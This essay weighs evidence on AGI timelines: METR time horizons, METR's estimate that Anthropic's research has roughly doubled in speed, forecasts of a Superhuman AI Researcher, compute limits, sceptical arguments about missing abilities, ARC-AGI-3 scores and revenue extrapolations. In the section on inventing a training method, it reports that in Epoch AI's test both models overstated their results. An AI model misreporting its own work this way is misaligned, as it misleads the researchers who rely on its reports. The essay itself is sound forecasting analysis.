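An error in METR's estimate of today's horizon changes the forecast far less than an error in the growth rate. If the estimate is 2.3 times too high, the faster trend reaches a year of work only about four months later. But growth may slow. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that the pace would drop that year or the next, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at a task, took up a sizable share of companies' computing power. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but eventually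 it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The November figures show no such slowdown yet.

Nobody knows which row of the table, if any, corresponds to AGI. Kokotajlo has cut the horizon he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one. A shorter horizon might be enough, because managers rarely assign a year's work as a single task. An AI with a horizon of a few weeks might manage a long project if it could divide the work and catch its own mistakes. But a longer horizon might be needed, because METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions and a definite score, and an AI that could do a year of such work might still fail at a negotiation that takes a person an afternoon.

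Our forecaster can't justify her median of mid-2038 just by requiring a longer task horizon for AGI. Even if the horizon doubles only every seven months, it would reach about 13,000 working years by then. She must expect the trend to slow or stop, or think that something other than the length of software tasks AI can complete will delay AGI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons measure how models perform on METR's own tasks. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they studied staff surveys, headcounts, training compute and the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and spoke to about 15 people there.

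METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's older scores were too low, which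 would exaggerate the acceleration, or perhaps Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Readers can't check much of the rest. METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. A reader who trusts METR should give the conclusion more weight than the public evidence alone supports, because METR saw more. METR's staff also had no obvious wish to find a large speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected substantial acceleration.

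METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In a separate evaluation from September, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### From Anthropic's speed-up to 2027

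Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They needed AI's own contribution to the speed-up, which they put at 1.7 times. One gets nearly the same figure by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated in several ways when such progress would produce SAR.

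| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress feeds on itself | During 2027 |
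| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets automation speed up further automation. Its date moves later if the runs must also match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. After weighing all the methods, the group forecast SAR in 2027 and a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028.

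The agreement among the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they depend heavily on data from one company. The full model has the further weakness that even Kokotajlo's version had given this speed-up a less than 4% chance, so the forecasters are now relying on the model's most extreme runs. They admit they have no firm explanation of why the model was wrong.

Keeping only those runs also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose someone had given a 4% chance to a true speed-up of 1.7 times. She thinks METR would report one with a probability of 70% if it were real and 10% if it weren't. After reading the assessment, her probability should be

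(0.04 × 0.70) / (0.04 × 0.70 + 0.96 × 0.10) ≈ 23%.

On these assumptions, she should take the report very seriously but still think the true figure is probably lower than reported. The best objection is that the starting estimate of 4% was too low. Six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 64%.

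### How much of the speed-up comes from computing power

The case for a later date begins with what caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, but not in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably increased its experimental compute, because a company whose researchers work faster has more ideas to test. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast.

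Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, worked out the shares with a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies the value of researchers' labour by the same factor as the company multiplies experimental compute, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration then falls from METR's 80% to 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. The next table combines this correction with METR's lower estimate from all developers, using the same logarithmic scale.

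| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 80% | 1.74 times |
| 2.0 times | 44% | 1.36 times |
| 1.4 times | 80% | 1.31 times |
| 1.4 times | 44% | 1.16 times |

If both corrections are right, the speed-up falls to 1.16 times. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, so that result would not be surprising.

Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same. But Anthropic must buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, so it may have added less computing power than the calculation implies. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. Nobody outside the company knows how steeply the cost rises. METR can't settle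 this publicly either, and Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

Our forecaster's colleagues can also answer that AI deserves credit for the extra experiments, since without AI's boost to researchers' productivity they would not have been worth running. That is a reasonable account of the past year, but a forecast depends more on whether the growth can continue, and a company can copy an AI researcher much faster than it can obtain chips. If Tadepalli is right, progress should stop accelerating once Anthropic has no more computing power to move from other uses. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration over the next twelve months, so the end of 2027 will be a fair time to check.

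### Whether researchers really work ten times faster

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If the two contributed equally before, and training compute has stayed on trend, software progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times for this speedup. Researchers also need experiments, so if labour and experimental compute matter equally, their labour must speed up by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on an uplift of perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty.

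Anthropic's staff reported something similar. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, the uplift reached 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Tadepalli thinks the figure is implausible. He tested a smaller one, seven times, by asking what a company should be willing to give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's model, losing a share *x* of experimental compute cancels out an uplift of *u* when

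*u*^0.55 × (1 − *x*)^0.45 = 1.

For an uplift of seven, *x* is 91%. Tadepalli's equivalent figure for staff is 98%, because a company gains less from hiring more people than from making the same people faster. Anthropic's researchers seem unlikely to accept either trade.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Putting 30% into the formula gives an uplift of only 1.3 times. Tadepalli's model then implies that AI speeds up overall progress by 10 to 12%, though he expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

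The comparison isn't entirely fair to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's researchers work at a different company with different models, and they were comparing current AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI at all. If GPT-5.2 had made them 1.5 times as fast, their total uplift would be about two, which is still far below ten or 12.

More experimental compute would narrow the gap. In Greenblatt's model, tripling software progress takes an uplift of about 7.4 times if compute stays on trend, but three times is enough if Anthropic raises compute in step with the uplift. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but an uplift of three or four times is much easier to reconcile with OpenAI's survey.

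We have good reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Experiments can be unreliable too. METR found that early-2025 models slowed down experienced open-source developers and that newer ones speed them up, but it now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refuse to work without AI on the tasks where they expect it to help most, which makes the measured speed-up too small.

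Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the uplift from how much code Anthropic produces, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Code can be counted, but it is only part of research. A commenter on Kwa's post described a team that could now test more product ideas for less money but still found good ones about as often as before.

### Whether software can keep improving without more chips

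Even if AI already speeds up research a lot, this may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Short-timeline forecasts assume that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and that this loop can run for a long time on roughly the same number of chips. Erdil objects that researchers find out what works by running experiments, so AI researchers would soon be waiting for computing power.

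How serious this is depends on how well extra labour can replace missing experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1, as in Greenblatt's model, more labour always helps, but if σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra labour can help. The table shows the effect on software progress when compute stays fixed and both inputs matter equally at the start.

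| σ | Effect of ten times the labour | Effect of unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

METR's assessment gives Erdil's opponents a good reply. If Anthropic's software progress has nearly tripled while its experimental compute stayed on trend, σ can't be as low as 0.5, because at that value even unlimited labour would only have doubled progress. The reply fails if Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute, so Erdil's objection is stronger if Tadepalli is right. Our forecaster shouldn't count Erdil's and Tadepalli's arguments as independent reasons for a later date, because both depend on experiments being hard to replace.

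A loop can also slow down because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, five doublings take about 3.4 years, and the pace keeps rising. If each takes 120% as long, five take about 7.4 years, and the pace keeps falling. A slight difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can therefore change the forecast by years, and nobody has measured that rate well enough to rule out either case. Better AI may also need fewer experiments for each discovery, which would help the loop continue. Even Erdil gives such a loop a 10 to 20% chance within three years.

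### Work without an answer key

The trends also come mostly from tasks whose results are easy to check. Greenblatt found in 2026 that AI could often complete massive software projects when a test could confirm the result, with time horizons far longer than on other software work. Developers use reinforcement learning on programming problems, where a computer can score millions of attempts. The choice of a research direction is hard to score automatically because it may take months to prove good or bad.

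Other measurements show the same pattern. Epoch AI examined several measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three, which mainly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

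Our forecaster's peers can point out that, according to Kinniment and colleagues, models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. If models improve quickly on both these tasks and programming, the lag between them may be short. For example, Naam found a factor of 33 between benchmark horizons and research work at OpenAI, which is about five doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, real work would be only 18 months behind the benchmarks.

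But the horizon on real work may also be growing more slowly. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than METR's 27 hours, or about 49 minutes, it has to double 11.3 times to reach 2,000 hours, which is a year of work. That would happen in spring 2030 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in mid-2033 if each takes seven. This version of the objection is the most useful to our forecaster, because it adds three years to the date from the slower benchmark trend. Even so, AI would be able to do a year of real research work five years before her median for AGI. To defend 2038, she has to argue that growth will slow further or that AGI will come long after that milestone.

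### Inventing a training method

Research into better ways to train AI matters especially for the feedback loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Each model ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results.

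This is strong evidence that those models were not SARs, though nobody had argued that they were. It is weaker evidence about 2027. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the problem. Because the newer models had already been exposed to the human method, their results don't show how much better they had become at inventing one. The test also covers only one discovery. The people who made it had probably tried many other ideas that failed, and a fair comparison would count that effort.

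More importantly, AI can speed up research without making discoveries alone. If it writes the code and runs the experiments, people have more time for ideas, and Anthropic could progress twice as fast even if its models still failed Epoch AI's test. That defends METR's estimate, but it isn't enough for SAR, which requires AI to do the inventing as well. If the best models at the end of 2027 still achieve only a small part of the gain from a new method they haven't seen, our forecaster's colleagues should move their date for SAR later. If models match the human result several times on different problems, she should move hers earlier.

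### From AI research to everything else

Even if the AI Futures Project is right about SAR, its forecast of TED-AI depends on how quickly superhuman AI researchers could produce AI that matches the best lawyers, scientists and managers. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment provides no evidence about this step. People with long timelines often argue that AI will need data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. A superhuman researcher could quickly improve a model's programming skills, but teaching it to run a hospital might require years of records showing which decisions turned out well.

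The AI Futures Project replies that learning from little data is itself a problem that AI researchers can work on. People become experts in medicine or law after reading far less than a language model does, so better methods must be possible, and superhuman researchers should be good at finding them. They could also build simulations and train general skills that carry over to many occupations. This may well be right, but the argument is about what such researchers could discover, and no trend measured so far tests it.

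Our forecaster can see how much this step matters by splitting her estimate in two. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to SAR by the end of 2028. If it arrives by then, she gives a 30% chance to TED-AI by the end of 2030, and otherwise 10%. Her total is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 20%.

Her colleagues might give SAR a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. They might give TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if SAR does, and the same 10% as she does otherwise, for a total of about 60%. If she accepts their 90% for SAR and keeps her other figures, her estimate rises only to 28%. If she keeps her 50% for SAR and accepts their 65% for TED-AI, it rises to about 38%. With these figures, they should spend more of their time on what happens after AI research is automated than on whether Anthropic's progress has doubled.

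## Arguments from abilities that AI still lacks

Our forecaster may accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still doubt that it will match top experts by 2030, because she thinks models lack some ability those experts have. Her argument then has three premises: the milestone requires the ability, current methods don't supply it, and supplying it will take until after 2030. People mostly argue about the second premise, but her timeline depends just as much on the other two.

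Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast shows how the third can fail. They predicted that computerisation would depend on how well programmers could plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* recounts how new methods overturned this prediction, most notably the switch to unsupervised learning, in which models learn from raw data.

### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that language models can't replace most office workers because they don't improve with practice. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. A human editor might start no better but would notice what the audience liked and improve every week, whereas a model learned his preferences during a session and lost them when it ended.

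Patel thought the usual remedies were inadequate. He compared written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving notes to the next. Reinforcement learning requires someone to build a practice environment for each part of the job. He therefore estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on Patel's podcast that even then, companies could collect enough data on each task to automate white-collar work within five years, but neither claim can be checked because progress continued.

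Patel's forecast is easier to test. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If, well before 2032, an AI video editor could work for him for six months and understand his channel as well as a human editor would, that would count against his argument. He also expected faulty early versions to give plenty of warning. He thought change would be rapid once the ability arrived, because copies of a model could pool what they had learned in different jobs.

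Two replies to the essay dispute different premises. Greenblatt thought people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well and adjusting, which AI could do through reinforcement learning. On this view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but these are differences of degree. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as people, so automating research might not require that ability. Kokotajlo accepted that the ability mattered but disputed the essay's date for it. He argued that an advance that seems due in 2032 could arrive in 2028 if AI research speeds up sharply that year.

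By December 2026, the published evidence had not settled whether models can learn a job over six months. Even tests on paid freelance projects give a model little time to get to know a client. Patel later took the view that automated researchers will fix the problem, which is close to Kokotajlo's objection.

### Moravec's paradox and common sense

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) attributes this to evolution. The brain has excellent algorithms for skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival because natural selection has had a very long time to improve them, whereas mathematics is too recent to have benefited in the same way.

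His argument starts from a comparison of computing power. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations a second, then over the billion seconds before the age of 30 it does

10⁹ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶) = 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations.

Frontier models already use more computing power in training than the human brain uses to learn, and far more data. Since they are still worse than people at many things, the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Erdil suggests identifying these skills by looking at how much people differ in them. Nearly everyone can walk and pick things up, but the best mathematicians are far ahead of the typical person, which suggests that evolution has done much more to refine movement than mathematical ability.

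Our forecaster's milestone covers only cognitive tasks, so slow progress in robotics doesn't delay it. Erdil's argument affects her date only if planning and common sense are also ancient skills of this kind. In his podcast with Barnett, he argued that they are, using two puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, a password was in exactly one of 16 numbered files, and if any file was empty, so were all lower-numbered files. The password therefore had to be in file 16, but models opened files at random. In the other, models could open any of ten files for $1 each and would win $3 for finding the password. They played, though the sensible choice was not to. Barnett had seen similar failures and thought engineers might fix them within a few years.

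Erdil also gave a way to estimate the delay. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at online research. If this advantage keeps shrinking as tasks become more like ordinary work, AI may need about as much computing power as the people it replaces. Eight billion brains, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, together do 8 × 10²⁴. Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so their total computing power would have to grow 2,000-fold, or double 11 times. At one doubling a year, that would take until the end of 2035, and at one every two years, until the end of 2046. If AI had to match only a tenth of humanity, it would need about three fewer doublings.

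Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology). The Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises his view that the paradox is better evidence of what AI technologists value than of which tasks are hard. People do have more reason to remember the surprising cases than the tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, or hard for both.

One successful prediction supports Erdil's version. In December 2024 he listed abstract mathematics, scientific reasoning and software engineering among the first kinds of work that AI would automate, and mechanics, plumbing and surgery among the later ones. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that order, though he has said he expected progress in mathematics to take longer. Progress would count against his view only if AI could manage long, untidy projects about as cheaply and reliably as it now writes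 software.

### Forming new concepts

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, thinks AI lacks something more basic, the ability to invent new concepts and revise old ones as people do when they meet something unfamiliar. He argues that language models mostly use concepts from their training data, and that more training of the same kind won't change this. Fixing it would require new ideas about how minds learn, and the number of people doing original work on that has grown far more slowly than spending on chips.

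Many people reply that they see nothing blocking AGI. Benson-Tilsen answers that bridges don't stay up just because nobody can think of a reason for them to fall. He put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10%, and later confirmed that his median was after 2035.

He has said he would change his mind substantially if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them. He would also be very surprised by a system that matched modern models after training on a thousandth of the human data. Neither a proof reached by working through the mechanical parts of a problem nor a single concept that a model helped to find would change his mind much.

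One objection is that most work requires no new concepts. An AI that used existing concepts skilfully might automate most remote jobs, and perhaps AI research too. This objection is weaker against our forecaster, because top human experts include scientists who invent concepts. But if AI can automate AI research without being able to invent concepts, the automated researchers may then discover how to build AI that can.

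### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

A test launched in March 2026 bears on all three arguments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. People could solve every environment, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

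| When | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best frontier models | Standard | Under 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | About 70% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted to OpenAI's models | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | About 79% |

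A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher September result to OpenAI's harness. Even so, the top score with the standard harness rose from almost nothing to 79% in eight months. An open-source entry that runs offline also won the year's separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

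An employer would care only whether the model and its software could do the job together. But if engineers must write new software for every occupation, automation will spread more slowly, much as Patel's argument predicts. Software that worked unchanged across many kinds of job would be much stronger evidence for an early AGI date.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count more against Erdil's claim about agency than against the other two sceptical arguments. In 2025 he saw no upward trend in general agentic skill, but the benchmark now shows one for exploring and setting goals. It doesn't test Moravec's original claim, because its designers excluded perception and quick reflexes, and it doesn't test whether a model could manage a difficult client.

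This weakens Patel's argument a little, because models can evidently learn something useful from one level to the next, and written notes help somewhat. But the designers meant each environment to take a person about 20 minutes at most, far less than six months in a job. The foundation also doesn't count a model's internal reasoning as moves, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% cost $26,000, so a high score doesn't mean that the model learned cheaply.

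Benson-Tilsen's argument is barely affected. The rules in each environment are new, but the designers built them from basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. A player has to combine these notions but doesn't have to invent a concept that nobody had before.

### What the mathematical proofs are evidence of

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

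The result surprised almost everyone. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year. As Yudkowsky argues in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so the result can't be explained as AI solving whichever famous problem happened to suit it, though that might explain its earlier successes.

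It's less clear that Claude formed new concepts. Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Making a connection is closer to what models had already done. In May, an OpenAI model used tools from a distant field to disprove a conjecture about distances between points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Alpöge says the Riemann proof descends from an older argument by Stepanov. Alpöge guided the work to the right setting, and Claude then moved far ahead of him, contributing dozens of ideas that amazed him.

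In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but doubted that it would generalise. A brilliant mathematician had steered the work for months, with the help of Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus had also heard of no new technique or concept in the proof, but this was weak evidence two days after the announcement, since mathematicians expect to spend months studying such a long proof.

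A less famous result from August is better evidence about whether AI can come up with new concepts. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros of Riemann's function lie where he predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that failed, and people did little more than encourage it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* quotes James Maynard of Oxford University, who thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper reporting the result seemed to supply one.

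One such idea doesn't meet Benson-Tilsen's standard, which requires producing concepts at a human scientist's rate. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, also said that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics. If mathematicians start regularly adopting definitions that first appeared in AI's proofs, Benson-Tilsen's argument will be seriously weakened.

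The proofs are most relevant to how soon AI can do AI research. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. Our forecaster should therefore raise her probability of an early Superhuman AI Researcher more than her probability that AI will soon match the best managers or doctors.

### Moving the criterion

Sceptics often name an ability that AI lacks, then name another once a model passes the test for it. The ARC series can look like an example. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025. This year's winning competition entry scored 91.25%, but by then the ARC Prize Foundation had already launched a third version. Its paper calls the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target".

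A new test is fair if the old one had stopped measuring the ability. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on many similar puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. Google's Gemini 3 used the series' number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. In January, the foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also listed exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the next version would require, before any model had a published score on it.

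People on the other side sometimes assume that a model has an ability because it passed the test. Suppose our forecaster gives a 30% chance that models can learn unfamiliar rules in general. A model with that ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it would pass 40% of the time after practising on similar puzzles. A pass should then raise her probability to

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.40) ≈ 49%.

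If the test is so unlike anything in training that a model without the ability would pass only 10% of the time, her probability rises to 79%.

Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason for caution. Developers train models on short tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to check, so models will look most impressive where people test them. He also dislikes having to name a minimal test, because a model might pass it in an uninteresting way and critics would then accuse him of changing his mind. He points out that people judge intent in criminal trials without a numerical test, so they should be able to judge understanding too.

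He's right that a good judgement doesn't always need a benchmark. But neither side in a criminal trial controls the jury, whereas a sceptic who alone decides what counts as understanding never has to admit being wrong. Our forecaster could ask several mathematicians to decide each year whether AI had produced concepts worth using, and agree beforehand to accept their answer.

She should also check which of her beliefs a result contradicts. If she said in 2025 that AI couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis without forming new concepts, she must now accept either that AI can form them or that the proof didn't need them. If she decides the proof didn't need them, she should be less confident about which other achievements require new concepts. Marcus's position is easier to defend on one point, because he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checking would help mathematics more than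 other fields, but it is harder to defend on speed, because he dismissed Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as fantasy.

### How much such an argument should change a date

An argument of this kind deserves weight if the forecaster described the ability before models were tested on it, can explain why the milestone requires it, and has some basis for estimating how long it will take to develop. Benson-Tilsen said clearly beforehand which mathematical successes wouldn't impress him, but he admits he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. Patel described the missing ability most concretely. He based his 2032 estimate partly on seven years being a long time in AI, since GPT-1 was only seven years old when he wrote. Erdil's estimate is the easiest to check because it depends on measurable quantities, but the link he draws between computing power and common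 sense is speculative.

Our forecaster can calculate how much a missing ability should lower her estimate. Suppose her colleagues' 60% for 2030 ignores the ability altogether. If she's certain that the milestone requires it and gives a one-in-three chance that someone supplies it in time, her estimate is 0.60 × 1/3 = 20%, exactly the figure she holds. If she's only 70% sure that the milestone requires it, her estimate becomes

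0.60 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 1/3) = 32%.

Both calculations assume that the ability is no more likely to arrive when the rest of AI is advancing quickly. Kokotajlo would reject this, because fast progress would also help researchers develop the missing ability. If the chance of developing it rises to 70% in cases where everything else is ready by 2030, her estimate becomes 47%.

Adding more abilities to the list strengthens her case less than she might expect. If she names three and gives each a 60% chance of arriving in time, multiplying gives a 22% chance that all three will. But if a single advance in how models learn would supply all three, the chance is still 60%. In their podcast, Barnett thought only one or two major obstacles might remain, while Erdil expected that solving each obstacle would reveal another. Unless she can explain why her three abilities need separate discoveries, she should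 count them as one.

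## What AI's economic usefulness shows

If models lack an ability that most jobs require, employers will find out when they try to replace workers with AI. Some forecasters therefore trust what customers pay for AI more than what models score on tests. A benchmark gives a model a clear task and everything it needs, while a paying customer has a whole job to get done, often with vague instructions and missing files. The customer will stop paying if checking the model's work takes longer than doing it. Revenue and wages are also both measured in money, so a forecaster can compare what the world pays for AI with what it pays people.

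### Erdil's extrapolation

In April 2025, Erdil used this comparison to argue for a date around 2045. He first estimated how much AI would earn if it did all remote work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and 46% of US wages go to jobs that people can do from home, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so a naive world estimate is $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because a smaller share of jobs in most countries can be done from home.

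Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. At a constant percentage growth rate, its revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown by a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion of annualised revenue per quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years. Erdil thought the second figure was far too pessimistic, so he assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He settled on a median of about 20 years and gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

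The internet was his precedent for a slowdown. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Since then it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation. Someone extending the trend in 2000 would have expected that revenue to exceed the size of the whole world economy by 2007.

### The same calculation with 2026 revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $100 billion of annualised revenue in July 2026. That is 1/200 of Erdil's $20 trillion. A stricter test is to compare it with everything the world pays its workers. They receive roughly half of a world output of more than $110 trillion, so $50 trillion is a reasonable round figure, 500 times the two companies' revenue. If revenue triples every year, it gets there in

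ln 500 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years.

The table repeats the calculation for slower growth. In its last three rows, revenue starts out tripling each year, but its growth rate falls by a fixed percentage each time revenue doubles, as on Erdil's middle path.

| Growth from July 2026 | Reaches $20 trillion (remote work) | Reaches $50 trillion (all pay) |
|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | Spring 2031 | Early 2032 |
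| Doubles every year | Early 2034 | Mid-2035 |
| Slows by 10% per doubling | Mid-2033 | Mid-2035 |
| Slows by 20% per doubling | Late 2037 | Late 2042 |
| Slows by 30% per doubling | Late 2047 | 2061 |

Our forecaster's median of mid-2038 is close to the date for remote work if growth slows by 20% per doubling. If it slows by 10% instead, the date is more than four years earlier, and nobody can estimate the slowdown well from a few years of data.

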